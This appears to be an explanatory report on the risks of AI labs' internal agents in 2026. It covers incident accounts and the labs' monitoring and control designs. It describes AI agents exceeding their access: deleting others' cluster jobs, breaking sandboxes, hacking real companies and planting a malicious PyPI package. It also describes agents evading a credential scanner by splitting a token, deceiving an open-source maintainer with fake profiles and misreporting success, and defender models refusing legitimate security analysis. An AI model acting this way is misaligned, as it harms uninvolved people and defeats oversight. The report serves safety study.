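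Outsiders know little about what a lab's agents can reach. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a US congressional office, asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter which internal systems a compromised model could access. According to the letter, this was one of several questions the company had not fully answered.

### Little supervision

A lab's employees can let agents work for hours without checking each step, and they have good reason to, since constant checking would cancel out much of the time saved. In its April document, Anthropic says it would consider serious harm from misbehaving models very unlikely if people heavily reviewed everything the models did, but would consider the risk higher if models carried out major technical work with as little oversight as senior employees. The document also describes staff using Mythos Preview both with and without frequent human interaction.

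The August Risk Report describes a case in which an agent deleted other people's work. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster (a large group of linked machines) with very sensitive resources. The agent had old instructions to start subagents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use nor the subagents. One subagent then deleted a large number of jobs (computing tasks running or waiting on the cluster).

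Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. It now has controls that would very likely have prevented the subagents from skipping permission checks.

Public users can make the same mistake, and many run Claude Code with permission checks bypassed. A mistaken deletion on a laptop destroys the user's own files, but the one on the cluster destroyed the work of people who had no part in the task and didn't know the agent was running. The employee's choice of settings and the agent's access to a shared system both contributed, so changing either would probably have limited the damage.

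Lab staff might supervise agents better than customers do, because they know their own systems well and some have studied how these models fail. But this helps only when they are watching, and Anthropic runs far too many agents for its staff to watch them all.

### An invented example of expected loss

A calculation with invented figures shows how these causes combine. Suppose one session in 100,000 leads to a harmful attempt, whether the agent is in a public product or inside a lab. The expected loss is the number of sessions multiplied by the chance of an attempt, the share of attempts that succeed, and the average loss per successful attempt.

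In public use, there are 1,000,000 sessions, so we expect 10 attempts. Safeguards and sandboxes stop 99% of them, leaving an average of 0.1 successful attempts. If each success costs $100, the expected loss is $10. Inside the lab, there are only 10,000 sessions, so we expect 0.1 attempts. Half of attempts there succeed, and each success costs $10 million, so the expected loss is 0.05 × $10 million, or $500,000.

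| Invented figures | Public use | Inside a lab | One customer with production access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected harmful attempts | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share that get through | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Expected successful attempts | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss from each success | $100 | $10 million | $30 million |
| Expected loss | $10 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |

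The expected loss from internal use is 50,000 times that from public use, although the model is equally likely to attempt harm in each session. The lab has a hundredth of the sessions, but each attempt is 50 times as likely to succeed, and each success costs 100,000 times as much. Most of the difference comes from what the agent can reach. If the lab matched the public safeguards and let only 1% of attempts through, its expected loss would still be $10,000.

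A successful attempt is more likely in public use (about 10%) than inside the lab (about 5%). A lab operating under these conditions would probably see no loss and might conclude that its precautions were adequate, even though a record without incidents is weak evidence when the possible loss is large and rare.

The last column shows how a customer can reverse the comparison. Suppose the ticket company connects a public agent to its live bookings database, gives it an administrator's password and turns off the approval prompts. It runs 10,000 sessions, and half of the harmful attempts succeed, as in the lab. If each successful attempt wipes out bookings and costs $30 million in refunds and lost sales, the company's expected loss is $1.5 million, three times the lab's. Even if these sessions were only 1% of all public use, they would account for almost all of the expected loss from public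 use.

The lab could also reduce the expected loss by limiting its agents' access. If each agent token opened only one project, and the worst loss were $10,000, the expected loss would fall to $500 even if half of the attempts got through. In this example, the danger comes from the access the lab grants, which it could change without changing the model.

The calculation relies on crude assumptions. A newer model might attempt harm more or less often than an older one, and it might be better at getting past controls. The calculation also treats the loss as a sum of money, which fits a deleted database better than a corrupted training set. Finally, if a lab puts the same faulty instruction into thousands of sessions, as could have happened with the old instructions on Anthropic's cluster, the losses may come all at once. The average loss could be the same, but a lab might survive many small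 losses more easily than one enormous one.

Anthropic's August Risk Report broadly agrees with the example. It argues that catastrophic harm from known kinds of misbehaviour is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. One reason it gives is that outside customers probably use the models in question less than Anthropic's staff do, whereas in the example the public runs a hundred times as many sessions. A model like Model 2 has no outside use.

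### Internal network rules before and after July 2026

A lab can restrict its network to limit what its agents can reach and make attacks less likely to succeed. The usual rule is to block all outbound connections except those on an allowlist. OpenAI described such a rule for its research systems in 2024.

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. It gave three reasons in its August account: Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, there were too many internal agents for the company's older access controls to handle, and the company was adding new infrastructure quickly. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the targets required for returning to their earlier work.

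Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Internal services now had to verify each other's identity before communicating, so a program that got onto the network could not automatically use every service there.

Some of Anthropic's controls specifically protect model weights. One limits how much data can leave the network in a given time, which helps because weights are very large files. Two people must approve access to the weights, and users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten such controls but withholds the caveats on six. Anthropic designed the protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies, and does not claim they would stop sophisticated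 insiders or the most capable state attackers.

The spring work largely missed evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran for Anthropic. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, an outside evaluator's environment had internet access by mistake, so Claude did not have to break out to get online. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

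After July, Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to follow stricter rules. Anthropic follows the same rules. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and can connect only to the model's programming interface. Evaluators keep the keys to that interface outside the sandbox and check the configuration before each evaluation. Before the real tests begin, they should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. Anthropic also moved its own high-risk security tests into more strongly isolated sandboxes.

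These rules would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic's evaluator, where the mistake was an open connection. They offer less protection against an agent that finds a flaw in the sandbox itself, because a rule that denies outbound connections depends on the machines that enforce it. During an evaluation in July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of their sandbox, then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since tightened the restrictions on its training containers.

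Network blocks also do little to prevent damage inside the lab. The agent that deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster didn't need an internet connection, because it was already on the same system as the jobs. To prevent such deletions, the lab has to limit what each agent can change on the cluster.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. The study assessed each company's internal use as a whole instead of a single model about to be released. A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it, so an assessment tied to public releases could come late or not at all.

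Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts). The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with its own tests, published documents and the results of an exercise in which one of its staff tested Anthropic's defences from inside the company.

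METR mainly examined whether internal agents could start a *rogue deployment*, its term for a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (the harmful actions the agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They did not have the means to make one highly robust, that is, able to survive serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

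The word "plausibly" matters here because METR was judging what agents could have done, not whether they had done it. The subagents on Anthropic's cluster partly illustrate such an opportunity, since for a time they ran with permission checks off and outside the company's automated monitoring. But they came from a task an employee had set, and there is no sign that they were trying to stay hidden.

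The assessment also has weaknesses, most of which METR acknowledges. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information. The companies could remove or anonymise such information, and METR mentioned these changes only when it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore cannot tell from the summary whether one company's agents had broader permissions or weaker supervision than another's.

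However, the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments. METR had less independence in a later review of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. They report that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change, but they based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report.

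The March findings are already dated. They came before Anthropic's security work in April, the failures in July and the disclosure of Model 2, so both the agents and the defences have changed since. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its October review and its 11-week investigation covered only Anthropic, so they do not update its findings on Google, Meta or OpenAI.

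## What happened when labs' own agents exceeded their access?

METR assessed what internal agents could have done in early 2026. That year, labs and outside testers also documented cases of agents exceeding their intended access. Most of these cases happened in evaluations, and several went unnoticed for months.

These incidents had different causes. Agents at OpenAI found flaws in the sandboxes meant to contain them. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, a configuration mistake left the internet reachable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access on purpose, and some of them used it against people who had nothing to do with the test. A lab can catch a configuration mistake by checking its settings before each run, but it can't easily check for a flaw that nobody knows about. Neither closing the network nor fixing sandbox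 flaws helps when the agent is supposed to be online.

| Setting | Agent | Access intended | Access obtained | Safeguards | Who was affected | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Anthropic subagents on a computing cluster | Work on an employee's open-ended task | Deletion of other jobs on the cluster | Permission checks off, no monitoring | People whose jobs disappeared | Anthropic, once the jobs were gone |
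| Evaluation, during a trial of staff use | OpenAI's long-running model | Posting results to internal Slack | Public post on GitHub | Sandbox on | OpenAI, whose result became public | OpenAI, quickly |
| Evaluation | OpenAI models in a security test | Sealed sandbox | Internet and Hugging Face's systems | Some removed | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the same month |
| Evaluation | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | No internet | An outside party's machine | Security safeguards off | The machine's owner and one person whose data it held | Anthropic, after about seven months |
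| Evaluation | Claude Opus 4.7 | No internet | A company's live application and user data | Security safeguards off | The company and its users | Anthropic, within about three months |
| Evaluation | Anthropic's internal research model | No internet | Outsiders' applications and cloud accounts | Security safeguards off | Unrelated organisations | Anthropic, within about three months |
| Evaluation | Claude Mythos 5 | No internet | PyPI, 15 outside systems and a company's database | Security safeguards off | Security companies | Anthropic, within about three months |
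| Evaluation | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in UK tests | Internet access to solve one exercise | Actions against real targets | Security safeguards off | Real people and organisations | The UK institute, within about a week |
| Training | OpenAI agents in training containers | Their own containers | OpenAI's research infrastructure | Container sandbox | OpenAI | OpenAI, on July 20 |

### OpenAI's long-running model

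Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and let a limited group use it internally under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a sandbox's limits, but this one often kept trying, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

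In one of OpenAI's tests, a model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which tell entrants to submit to a public page on GitHub. The sandbox should have blocked the upload. Earlier models had given up at this point, but after about an hour this one found a vulnerability in the sandbox and published the result.

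The two sets of instructions conflicted, so a careless person might also have posted the result in the wrong place. But the agent spent an hour looking for a way through the sandbox, which is harder to excuse.

The leak did little harm because it revealed only a better way to train a small model, but OpenAI could not undo it. The company closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same contest. If the leak had contained customer data, closing the submission would have helped just as little.

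In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved. Their solutions were private, so it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model found a way past it. This was not a misunderstanding, because the model told the user, and wrote in its own reasoning, that it was taking these steps to get around the control.

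OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Its controls had mostly judged one action at a time, so a series of steps could pass even if OpenAI would never have approved their combined result. OpenAI had also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, and it trained the new model to remember them better. It restored limited access after it added a system to monitor whole trajectories. By July 20, several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no further serious circumvention by this model.

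Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one miss, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried but failed to enter some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The low rating is reasonable for a command confined to one container, but with wider permissions the same command could have destroyed other people's work.

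### The deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster

Other people did lose work when the Anthropic subagent deleted jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. The incident must have happened in the first half of 2026 or shortly after, because the Risk Report that describes it covers February to mid-July.

The subagent's permission checks were off, so it could carry out the deletion without an attack or a sandbox flaw. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake, and if so, it involved no bad intent either.

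According to the Risk Report passage that thezvi quotes, the company's offline monitoring still misses some employees and some use on its most sensitive clusters.

Missing jobs are easy to notice. If the subagent had instead copied a file or changed one line of someone's code, nothing obvious would have alerted anyone, and without monitoring there would have been no record to search later. The fact that few cases are known from staff use is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare.

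### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's most serious case began as a cybersecurity evaluation in July. The models ran with some safeguards removed, in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They found a vulnerability in the sandbox unknown to the company and used it to get online, according to BTPM's public radio report *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*. They then correctly inferred that the answer to the evaluation was available on Hugging Face, and broke into its systems. OpenAI said at the time that the models were trying to cheat on the test.

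Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models. It first tried to defend itself with Claude Opus and Fable models, but they refused because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to a model from Z.ai, a Chinese company. For a while, the attacking models had fewer restrictions on security work than the models Hugging Face was using for defense.

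OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21 and called it an unprecedented cyber incident. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told BTPM that such incidents are preventable. He said OpenAI could have asked the agent to look for weaknesses in the sandbox before putting it inside, and could have had another AI system read its output during the test. Even if the search had missed the flaw, the second system could have raised an alarm when the agent got online.

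Days after the disclosure, OpenAI said it had found three more incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the company had paused testing while it improved its sandboxes.

Damage to OpenAI's training systems also led to the temporary shutdown of its training containers on July 20. thezvi treats this damage and the attack on Hugging Face as parts of one chain of failures, and argues that most of the harm was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. He uses this to criticise Anthropic's risk analysis, which concentrates on harm that a model intends. The criticism is fair, because an agent can corrupt a training run while pursuing a high score on a task, and the lab has to deal with the same damage whether or not the agent intended it.

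### Anthropic's four break-ins

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own evaluation records for anything similar. By the next day it had found three incidents. On July 27 it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the evaluations. Neither of the two organisations it initially reached had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found another incident, which had happened in January.

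All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, a standard security test in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but did not limit where it could look. Claude could actually reach the internet because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models had their usual safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that come with Anthropic's products. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody stepped in.

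In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its time attacking the intended target, a fictional company, without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. In the run Anthropic examined most closely, the model downloaded the email addresses of all the company's users, read private chat histories and deleted a user's account. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents it then knew of.

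The evaluation automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, while the internal research model was still midway through the task. The model searched for the machine, scanning about 9,000 possible targets and breaking into systems belonging to unrelated organisations. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

Claude Mythos 5 planted a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install most Python software. It spent most of the session trying to get an account there. At one point it was looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to get an email address for the account. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely check new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model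 used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour, but Anthropic did not learn of the attack until its July review. The session ended while the model was preparing another malicious package.

The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise because it could no longer finish, but another configuration mistake stopped the quit command from working. It tried to quit seven more times during the session. It also broke into an outside party's machine, gained administrator access, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it had used up its computing budget.

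Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to quit. That seems right about the model, but the evaluation's failure was arguably the worst of the four, since a working way to quit might well have prevented the break-in.

In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The record supports this. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, and the January incident came to light only because Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR.

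Anthropic later tested the missing safeguards on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The security classifiers that ship with Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two.

### What the counts leave out

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs, and six of them led to a break-in. That rate, about one in 23,500, doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack outsiders when it gets the opportunity.

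The 141,006 runs are those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. thezvi describes them all as having had open access, which is more than Anthropic claimed. If, hypothetically, only 6,000 had a working connection, the rate among those would be one in 1,000. It would be higher still among runs in which the intended target was unreachable, since that is when most of these models started looking elsewhere. The count also includes only successful break-ins, not any failed attempts.

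The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set that included the January incident, in which the internet was reachable.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations that had nothing to do with security. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

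This is better evidence that Anthropic has not overlooked another similar break-in, if Claude is a reliable judge of other Claude models' transcripts. It is weak evidence of how often agents break in, because most of the 481 million agents presumably never had the chance to reach an outside system. The wording also does not rule out milder cases, and searching transcripts cannot find activity that left none, such as that of the subagents on the cluster.

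### The UK tests with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute's sample is smaller but more useful. Between July 25 and 28, the institute ran one security exercise 122 times, using several models. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), an agent acted on its own against real targets on the internet. The institute had deliberately provided the internet connection, so this figure is closer to the rate of misbehaviour among agents that had the opportunity.

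These runs produced 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The figures don't show how many of the 122 runs used each model, and one run could produce several actions, so these counts can't be used to compare how likely the two models are to misbehave.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It hid the code inside a genuine repair. It also created fake online profiles to pressure the project's maintainer, as the Office of Rep. Casar recounted in an earlier letter to Anthropic. The agent had picked the wrong project, so even by its own reasoning it had nothing to gain.

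In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, considered this case alongside the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. It placed them at level 2 of its scale for loss of control and stressed that nobody had specifically authorised what the agents did. The UK institute had authorised an internet connection, but not the deception of a volunteer.

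Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the UK tests. It did so as a precaution, and wrote that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". It had not yet seen the transcripts when it published the new rating.

### Misconfiguration or misaligned models?

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told Claude there was no internet access, and security exercises often include realistic targets. Claude also kept working on its assigned task and showed no goals of its own. According to Anthropic, the models attacked real companies because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the companies were part of a simulation.

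The July evidence already fit this account poorly. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised at some point that the company was real but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, then decided that the internet must be simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

By August 31, Anthropic was describing the incidents as failures of both operational security and alignment. In its later assessment, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now identifies two faults in the models. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and *recklessness* means continuing with a task even when this could cause harm.

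The main evidence against Mythos 5 comes from experiments with its transcript. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs after about 1% of its actions. It was evidently able to recognise them, but rarely did so while it had a task to finish.

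Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after changing what it had just seen. At one of these points, just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of restarts in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the new evidence. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have made the attack less likely. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of restarts.

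The experiments show that the false belief cannot explain as much as Anthropic first thought. They don't prove that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real companies. Anthropic also found hints in the model's internal activity of doubts that did not appear in its written reasoning, but it considers those results inconclusive.

The setup explains more of what Opus 4.7 did. When Anthropic questioned it at points during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system. Asked who had given that permission, it always said that nobody had. When Anthropic added a notice to the company's site forbidding access, the share of restarts in which the model did anything to the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. A direct prohibition in the prompt reduced the share to zero.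 Clear instructions would probably have prevented this break-in, but a model still behaves badly if it assumes it may attack a real company until someone forbids it.

Anthropic's main reason for optimism in July was the research model, which was the most recent of the three and had stopped by itself. But when Anthropic restarted it at the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic gave the model a way to end the task without penalty, however, it quit every time within four steps of discovering that its target had gone. An impossible task with no exit seems to have been a large part of the problem, as it was for Opus 4.6 in January.

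Instructions also became less effective within a few steps. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the permitted scope immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. A single sentence at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have less effect than an evaluator would hope.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the evaluations had been sealed off as intended, and it is almost certainly right. But the choice of model also mattered. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The same faulty setup would presumably have led to less damage with one of the newer models.

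The 30% is hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. But Mythos 5 had also said that the real internet was simulated, so the statement is not very reassuring.

Network misconfiguration also doesn't explain the cases elsewhere. OpenAI's models got out of closed sandboxes, and the UK institute's agents had internet access by design. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, when nobody is telling them to carry out a cyberattack. That may be true of Claude, but OpenAI's long-running model broke through its sandbox while trying to submit a contest entry, not while doing security work.

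Training may be part of the cause. A model can learn to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating, or if it can't complete them honestly. In a review in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises) in its main training mix for these and other problems. To see what such flaws could do, it trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside infrastructure. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

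The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so in the summer's incidents. Anthropic later searched for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. If the training environments had been directly rewarding the biased reasoning, one would expect it to have become more common during training, but it did not. Additional training aimed at good behaviour reduced it.

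Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. It has since added one, and thinks its tests probably have other gaps.

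## How are agents monitored in each setting?

Several incidents in 2026 were discovered only because computing jobs disappeared or because a lab searched its old records. *Offline monitoring* means reviewing an agent's records after it has acted. *Real-time monitoring* means reviewing them while the agent acts, with the ability to block an action or stop the session. Offline monitoring is cheaper and doesn't slow anyone's work, but it happens too late to prevent an agent from leaking a file.

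In public use, a lab mainly looks for harmful users, such as a criminal who wants help breaking into a bank. Inside the lab, employees usually have an honest purpose, but the lab must also look for agents that do harmful things the employee never asked for.

### One flagged action at OpenAI

Suppose an agent learning to repair programs in an OpenAI training run can't download a library it needs, so it starts looking for a password that opens another container. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what should happen next.

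As the model produces each token (a word or piece of a word), detectors check its internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes to produce that token. If a detector is triggered, it passes the case to an automated investigator, and more worrying cases go on to investigators that use more computation. The investigators check the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of its activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

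OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the activity. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, doubt leads to a pause, which is an improvement on what happened in the spring. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, OpenAI has acknowledged that in late May an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation, but that nobody escalated it as a significant issue. The breach of Hugging Face followed in July.

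The agent could keep working for an hour across the two half-hours. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package was on PyPI for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. The duty to pause therefore limits long campaigns better than quick attacks.

Before the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal deployments of its frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or every other use of a model with tools. It now requires the new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, after deciding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools, including ordinary staff use. The rule does not cover ordinary staff use of Sol, although OpenAI's older monitoring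 of internal coding agents may.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running models, not training them) being monitored. The median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600 of compute a day at customer prices, so monitoring all of it would add about $120. The percentage varies substantially between workloads. A spokesperson said the cost reflects internal research and will not be passed on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so the 20% can't be converted into a share of the company's budget.

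### Why most alarms may be false

A monitor that classifies nearly every session correctly can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose a lab runs 1,000,000 sessions, 10 of which are harmful, and its monitor detects 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The monitor flags 9 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct.

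This is a good reason to use several stages. If an automated investigator then clears 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 10 false alerts and 8 real ones remain. Staff read 18 cases instead of 1,009, but the lab misses one more harmful session.

The figure of 10 in a million is invented, and some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of them, and severe misrepresentation of success about as often. For example, some agents merged code into a project's main version without permission, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

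If 2% of the million sessions were harmful, the same monitor would produce 18,000 real alerts and about 980 false ones, so about 95% of alerts would be real. The lab would have more real alerts than its staff could read. Few of them would justify paging the security team, so the lab has to decide which kinds of harm do before it can judge whether its monitor is any good.

Frequent false alarms also make people careless. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about its training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. These warnings concerned training tasks, not agents' actions, but the same temptation leads users to approve permission prompts without reading them. Under OpenAI's rule, any false alarm that staff can't clear in time also stops someone's research. If this happens often, researchers will want a higher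 threshold for alerts, which would let more real problems go undetected.

### Why OpenAI watches whole trajectories

A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of an agent's reasoning and actions on a task. OpenAI began monitoring trajectories after its long-running model got past a scanner that checked for credentials. The scanner blocked the model's first attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and put them back together only when the program ran, so the scanner never had the complete token to detect.

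After an attempt is blocked, an agent can create two harmless strings and then run a command that joins them. Checking each action separately would not reveal the purpose, and blocking every command that joins strings would make the agent useless because programs do this constantly. To detect the purpose, the monitor has to check these actions together with the blocked attempt from a few steps earlier.

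OpenAI's trajectory monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions. The user knows the task but also wants it finished, and so may be inclined to believe that the alarm is false.

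The replay test, in which the new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's earlier misbehaviour, is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that this works. OpenAI reconstructed only a small set of situations and did not publish how many there were or what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught. When OpenAI ran the model again, it did not always misbehave in the same way, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstructions were imperfect, so the old and new safeguards may not have faced identical actions. The test also used failures that OpenAI already knew about and had studied while designing the safeguards, and a monitor will usually do better on those than on new ones.

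The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less. It says it is doing this without weakening the safeguards, but the published replay does not show that the tuned version would catch as much as the first.

One of the misses deserves more concern than OpenAI's low severity rating suggests. The model started a second copy of Codex with the sandbox and approval prompts switched off in order to use a command-line tool, although it could have reached the tool without doing so. This caused no harm, but the deletion of jobs on Anthropic's cluster began in much the same way, when an agent started subagents with their permission checks off.

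### What Anthropic reviews afterwards

For staff use, Anthropic has relied heavily on offline monitoring, in which Claude models read the records of other Claude models. The rates below come from Anthropic's August Risk Report, as reported in the security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The last column is calculated from these rates and shows the chance that a random sample at each rate includes at least one of 10 harmful items.

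| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share reviewed | Chance of including any of 10 harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent programs | Output only | All | 100% |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 40% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding-agent programs | Prompt and output | 25% | 94% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 2% |
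| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, applied inconsistently | 0.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 reads only the outputs, while Claude Opus 4.8 reads both prompts and outputs. Both are less capable than Mythos 5 and Model 2, which the company used heavily internally. An older model is cheaper to run and its faults are better known, but it may not correctly interpret everything a newer one does.

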